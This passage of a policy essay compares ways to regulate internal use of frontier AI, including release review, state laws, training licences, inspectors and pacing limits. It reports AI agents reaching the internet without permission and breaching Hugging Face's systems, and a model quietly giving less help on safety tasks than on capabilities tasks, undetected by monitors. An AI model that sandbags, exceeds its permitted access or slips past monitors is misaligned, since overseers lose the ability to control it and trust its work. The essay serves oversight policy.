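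Williams's explanation fits the evidence better, but it is only partly reassuring, because an overcautious model can slow safety research relative to capabilities research as a hostile one can, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behavior. In records of ordinary work by OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to give less help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks, compared with 0.11% of capabilities tasks. A monitor that searched only for such statements would have found very little, since most of the gap in the experiment remained after OpenAI removed the runs containing them.

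A release review would probably have missed the problem too. Few customers ask a model to do safety research, so a reviewer focused on customer use would have had no obvious reason to test it. OpenAI released Astra in September and published these results on November 4.

### Does delaying a release increase the risk?

A rule that delays release might do harm if the period before release is dangerous. A three-month delay doesn't in itself add three months of internal use, because developers continue to use models internally after releasing them, but it can change the conditions of that use.

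While a model's release is delayed, customers can't report its faults and independent researchers can't study it. In California, a developer has to publish a report on a new model's risks only when it makes the model available to others, so delaying the release also delays the report. Meanwhile, the company may be using the model to build its successor, which may already exist by the time outsiders can examine the first model.

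A delay may also leave the company with spare chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can run 100,000 agents and would reserve 70,000 for customers of its new model. If half of that reserved capacity has no other use during the delay, the company can increase its internal agents from 30,000 to 65,000. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company would still need chips to serve customers using the previous model.

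#### Lost revenue and what officials learn

A company loses revenue while a model's release is delayed, so it has a strong reason to answer a regulator's questions quickly. The delays that the US government caused in the summer of 2026 each lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for much extra risk to build up.

Stix and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this pressure will last. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company might gain more by using its best model itself than by selling access to it. Keeping the model private would also stop competitors from using it for their own research. A company that expected to reach much more capable AI first in this way might welcome a delay, or never ask for permission to release anything. Safe Superintelligence plans no product before it has built a safe superintelligence, so it already has no sales to lose.

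The other reply is that the state learns from a review what a company has. Officials who might otherwise learn about a model on the same day as everybody else can examine it before the launch and perhaps prepare for attacks by people who will soon have something similar. This partly answers the complaint about secrecy, although the public remains uninformed. The review also comes late, when the product is nearly finished, so officials learn little about what the model did during its months inside the company. They learn nothing from reviews about models that the company never submits.

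A review lasting a few weeks therefore probably adds little risk, and may reduce it if officials learn something useful. The objection is much stronger against a long or indefinite ban on release that leaves internal use unrestricted. Such a ban would keep outsiders from scrutinizing the most capable models just as those models became most useful for building their successors. It would also give the company a reason to profit from internal use instead.

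### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal directly with internal use. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents they cover include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Under these laws, the risk can come from a model's development, storage or use as well as its release, so an unreleased model can also pose a catastrophic risk.

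California's SB 53 is the only one in force. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft, how they manage the risks of internal use (such as a model circumventing oversight), and how they review those risks before using a model "extensively" in-house. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

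New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the original version because its duties were broad and not specific enough. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers less freedom than California does over when they submit summaries, and much less time to report an incident.

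Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of leading AI models. Most provisions take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result and requires them to publish the audit report with appropriate redactions.

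| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (as the Senate passed it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force | January 1, 2027 | Mostly January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts |
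| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must developers register with the state? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

#### What the laws leave open

None of these laws sets a minimum standard for safety practices. A developer has to describe how it manages internal risk and then follow that description, even if the practices it describes are weak. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that nothing in the laws requires the practices to be any good. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company has followed its plan, without assessing whether the plan would work.

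Officials will also find it hard to check what companies tell them. They receive summaries without the underlying test results, and in California a single science adviser reviews the assessments. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after companies opposed it. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks don't name who is responsible for producing the quarterly summaries. California can penalize a company that makes materially misleading statements or breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't let officials stop the company from using a dangerous model internally.

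The laws don't define "extensively", and they let developers decide when a change to a model is large enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little every day in February while also giving it new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, although no single change was large enough to report. A quarterly summary would at least cover the updated model, but only as the company chose to describe it.

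The definition of a reportable incident is narrow as well. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, concluded that even the Hugging Face breach apparently didn't qualify under any of the three laws.

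In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws. By that standard, the law's narrow definition of an incident is a serious flaw, because it excludes many of the events lawmakers would learn most from. Singer and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This could happen entirely inside a company and, at the speed they fear, between one quarterly summary and the next.

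## Controls at other points than release

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, wants regulators to stop using public release as the main safety checkpoint. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she argues that companies have such strong commercial reasons to launch fast that any test or approval beforehand "will be under a lot of pressure to happen quickly". Losing revenue during a review gives a developer reason to rush the reviewers as well as to fix the model.

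Dario Amodei's proposals moved away from release during 2026. In June he wanted AI models to pass technical inspections before they ship, as aircraft do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wanted a law that also covers training and internal use. It would apply only to the leading companies and rest on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes:

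1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
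3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model could not help to build the next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no values.

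None of these proposals is law. How much each would help depends on which routes to loss of control it addresses and what officials would need to observe to enforce it.

### Permission to train

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026 calls for developers to convince outside specialists that each system is "safe to train and safe to deploy", which would put the burden of proof on developers from the start. Bengio also wants governments to license leading AI systems as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance.

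This control covers the most risks, because a model that nobody trains can't go rogue, copy itself, sabotage its successor or have its weights stolen. But officials would have the least evidence at this point, since there is no model to test, so they would have to judge the developer instead. They could ask who will be able to open the checkpoints, whether monitoring will cover every training run, and which older models will write the code and grade the answers. That makes this a good point to check whether the older models might sabotage the new one.

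Officials would not be able to predict with much confidence what the finished model could do. AISI's specialists expected no model released in 2026 to solve their hardest cyber range, but two did. "Safe to train" would therefore have to mean that the precautions are adequate even if the model turns out much more capable than expected.

Anthropic has shown roughly what such a check might involve. It delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that inspectors would find many issues to examine before a training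 run, even at a company that wants to be known for its caution.

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need many chips. Anthropic's June framework relied on this by covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it wants to switch to thresholds based on capability. Those would fit the danger better, but violations would be harder to detect from outside.

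Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one body could deal with all the risks of such a general technology. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on that body, and calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power". Limiting licenses to a few companies and a few kinds of catastrophe would partly answer the first objection. The objection about political pressure and concentrated power has become stronger since he wrote, because the government recalled Anthropic's models in June without giving a reason. A refusal to allow training would be even harder to challenge than a recall, since the company could never show that the model would have been harmless. Protecting against abuse would require at least published criteria and a right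 of appeal.

### Permission for internal use

Officials can test a model once its training ends. Anthropic and OpenAI already run their own checks before staff may use a new model, and Amodei's second principle would let a regulator refuse permission for that use. The regulator could also grant permission with conditions. A model might start with little access to the company's systems and none to its successor's training, then gain more as evidence accumulated.

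This is the most direct control on rogue deployments and sabotage, because it applies when a model first gets an employee's permissions. It would also reduce the chance that an agent finds a way to copy its weights, but it would do nothing about gradual handover in the wider economy.

However, a model can act before anyone has permission to use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, were taking the sort of test that a regulator would probably require before deciding whether to permit use. A law that defined internal use as ordinary work by staff would apply earlier than release control but still miss such incidents, so it would also have to set security conditions for training and testing with tools.

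Internal use also has no launch date, and models change gradually, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require new permission. It would then need the company's own logs to find out whether such a change had happened. Waiting for permission could set the company back considerably, because its best model may be most valuable for doing research. But Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so a short wait seems tolerable.

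### Assessing the strongest models every quarter

Toner suggests regularly assessing each company's most capable models, released or not, perhaps every quarter. No launch would depend on the date of an assessment, so there would be less pressure to hurry. Officials would also not need to decide when training ends and internal use begins.

METR's study of four companies in February and March 2026 was close to a trial of this idea. It identified the risk in advance, finding that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. OpenAI's agents broke out about four months later. The study didn't prevent the breach, and nobody had a legal duty to act on its finding. Toner's wider proposal would help here, because it also includes a technically capable government agency, outside audits and legal liability for companies that take unreasonable risks.

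If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly assessments. A model that finished training the day after an assessment could operate without being assessed for most of a quarter. An agency could reduce this delay by requiring an extra assessment whenever a new model clearly outperformed the previous one.

Companies could also game the exercise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz values the risk reports that companies now publish, but he can't see how to specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and has another that it treats as the real one. Assessors who test the models would be harder to mislead than officials who only read reports, but they would still depend on the company to tell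 them which models it has.

Regular assessments could also track how much of AI research people still direct. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their research they have automated. These reports would reveal a gradual handover of control to AI inside those companies. They would not cover hospitals or benefits agencies, so preventing a handover there would require rules for the organizations that use AI.

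### Incident reports and inspectors

A university hired Anna August, an AI auditor, to examine a chatbot that answered general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. August reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that the chatbot had started opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. Engineers had noticed this in the logs and fixed it, but nobody had to record it. August considers this a near miss, the kind of event a reporting system should catch.

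She proposes measures that do not require anyone to slow AI development: companies would register frontier models before deployment, report incidents within a fixed legal deadline, and accept independent audits of testing environments as well as products.

Requiring AI companies to report near misses may prevent worse incidents later. Staff at OpenAI noticed around May 26 that agents had reached the internet without permission. If the company had been required to report this within 72 hours, an outside agency would have known nearly six weeks before the agents got out again on July 8. Existing state laws define an incident too narrowly to require such reports. A broad definition could bring in too many reports for a small agency to review, since OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. The agency would need enough skilled staff to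 find the few that matter.

The signatories of the *Paris Call*, a declaration of November 9, 2026, agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including possible losses of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways of interrupting them. Governments plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers.

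Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the declaration, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The declaration names loss of control, which the American executive order of June does not, but at present it relies on voluntary compliance.

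#### Inspectors with an employee's access

Inspectors inside an AI company don't have to wait for it to report problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's staff. The inspectors would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such inspectors, and OpenAI has promised to admit them.

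On-site inspectors could find signs of rogue deployments, attempts to copy weights, and sabotage while these were still under way. The other controls also depend on inspectors, because a regulator with no one on site can't tell whether a company is secretly using a model it has agreed not to use.

But Mowshowitz reports that companies don't give evaluators the full access of an employee, because they have valuable secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. Inspectors who spend years in a company may also start to adopt its views. Even with full access, they could make bad judgments. OpenAI's own staff identified the source of the June alarm and still let the test continue. An inspector might have done the same, though with less reason to want the test finished.

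Ball opposes licensing but supports a form of inspection. He would like private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research to carry out inspections resembling audits and to answer questions from federal officials. His support makes inspection the least disputed of the proposals. Inspection exposes company secrets, but it takes little time away from development and gives no official the power to choose which models exist. Inspectors therefore can't stop anything themselves, and someone with authority has to act on what they find.

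### Limits on the pace of development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. It warns that automated AI research could produce systems faster than people can learn to understand or control them, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asks the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier". It seeks the ability to slow down, but does not yet ask anyone to do so.

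Some signatories had doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

#### What a waiting period would do

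Amodei's fourth principle is a concrete tool of this kind. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI systems from improving their successors in an ever faster loop. Suppose that building a new generation takes *T* days, that the work can't begin without the newest model's help, and that the law imposes a wait of *W* days. Each generation then takes *T* + *W* days. With invented values for *T*, the results are:

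| Days to build a generation without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 134 | 180 | 210 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 10 | 24 | 70 | 100 |

A 90-day wait less than doubles the time per model generation if the work takes 120 days, but multiplies it by ten if AI has reduced the work to 10 days. The wait therefore slows development proportionally more when development is faster. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the work during the wait.

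Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this grossly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and says the company may lengthen the wait. Häggström's figures are a good argument against relying on Anthropic's version, but a weaker one against the version Amodei wants in law.

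Either version would be hard to enforce. The exemption for safety work makes sense, because a wait that stopped safety research would defeat its own purpose. But as OpenAI's matched tasks for GPT-6 Astra showed, the same programming work can look like either safety or capabilities research, so an inspector could struggle to tell which kind a model was doing. A company might also improve its models in small steps, none of which produced a "much more capable" model.

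The fifth principle would be even harder, because somebody has to decide how much capability is acceptable for a given level of safety. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak also favors a cap on the rate of progress but doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

#### Stopping altogether

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest limit in September. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and supervise their removal. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. After the pause, advanced systems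 would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

If the ban worked, it would cover all four routes for the most capable systems. It is also the only one of these proposals that addresses the view that no safeguard could control such a system. But the bill defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That may describe models already on sale, in which case companies would have to withdraw products that millions of people use. Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump had told the UN a day earlier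 that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

#### China

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. Trump has used it to argue for milder rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine domestic rules with measures to slow China's progress, such as blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centers and cracking down on distillation. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills on chips and equipment that he wants Congress to pass.

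He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and each new generation of models would bring another wait. The objection is therefore serious for repeated waits that China doesn't share, but weak against inspections and incident reports, which hardly delay anything.

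Export controls may protect the lead but make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. A Chinese official who accepts that description has little reason to trust an American request to slow down together. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would require much less of either side than an agreement to slow down.

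#### Rules written by the companies they govern

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, similarly argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

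Some evidence supports the complaint. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic pitched a draft bill that would let the government block a release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Few models would provably meet that standard before release, so the bill might have restrained Anthropic very little.

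The November plan looks less self-serving. It exempts smaller companies, lets states pass stricter laws, and keeps companies liable for the harm they cause even if they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask for a ban on stricter state laws and for immunity if it followed the rules. But a startup would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival. The companies also know far more about the technology than the officials who would write the detailed rules, and Bengio's demand for scientific independence from the companies is a reasonable response to that problem.

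### Why lawmakers keep returning to release

Release has some advantages over other checkpoints. A launch is public, so a company can't easily break the rule in secret, and officials don't need to be based at the company to notice. Lawyers can define release as making a model available to a third party, but nobody has yet defined "extensive" internal use. Controlling release also fits an approach that governments already use for medicines and aircraft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on the bill in September. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before they allow its deployment.

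Toner's objection about time pressure also applies to checks on internal use. A company that wants its best model to start on research tomorrow has as much reason to rush such a check as to rush a launch. Rushing would also be harder to notice, because the check would take place out of public view.

A government could enforce rules that officials can't easily check by refusing to approve a product until the developer had admitted inspectors, reported its near misses and observed the waiting period. Companies that need customers would have a commercial reason to comply. This would not work on a developer that never intends to sell its model, or on one that publishes weights from a country with no such rule.

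| Control | Routes it reaches | What officials must see | Who enforces it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | All four, for models it stops | Computing power, security and training plans | Licensing agency | Delayed benefits; power concentrated in one body | No model to test yet; training continues abroad |
| Permission for internal use | Rogue deployment, sabotage, and escape from the developer | Unreleased models and their permissions | Licensing agency with inspectors | Slower research at the company | Agents act during training and testing, before permission |
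| Quarterly assessment | Rogue deployment, escape and sabotage, if somebody acts on the findings | Each company's strongest models, released or not | Agency or outside assessors | Staff time and exposed secrets | New models appear between assessments; nobody has to act |
| Incident reports and inspectors | Rogue deployment, escape and sabotage, once there are warning signs | Near misses, logs and daily work | Agency that receives the reports | Exposed secrets; many reports to sort | Restricted access; inspectors too close to the company |
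| Limits on pace | Sabotage most directly; the others by giving people time | How staff use new models in research | National agency, and eventually other governments | Delayed benefits; a smaller lead over rivals | Older models continue the work; research passes as safety work; rivals don't slow down |
| Release control | Open-weight escape strongly; sabotage and hosted escape partly; handover slightly | The finished model and its launch | Agency or government order | Delayed products | Misses internal use and foreign releases; reviewers face pressure to hurry |
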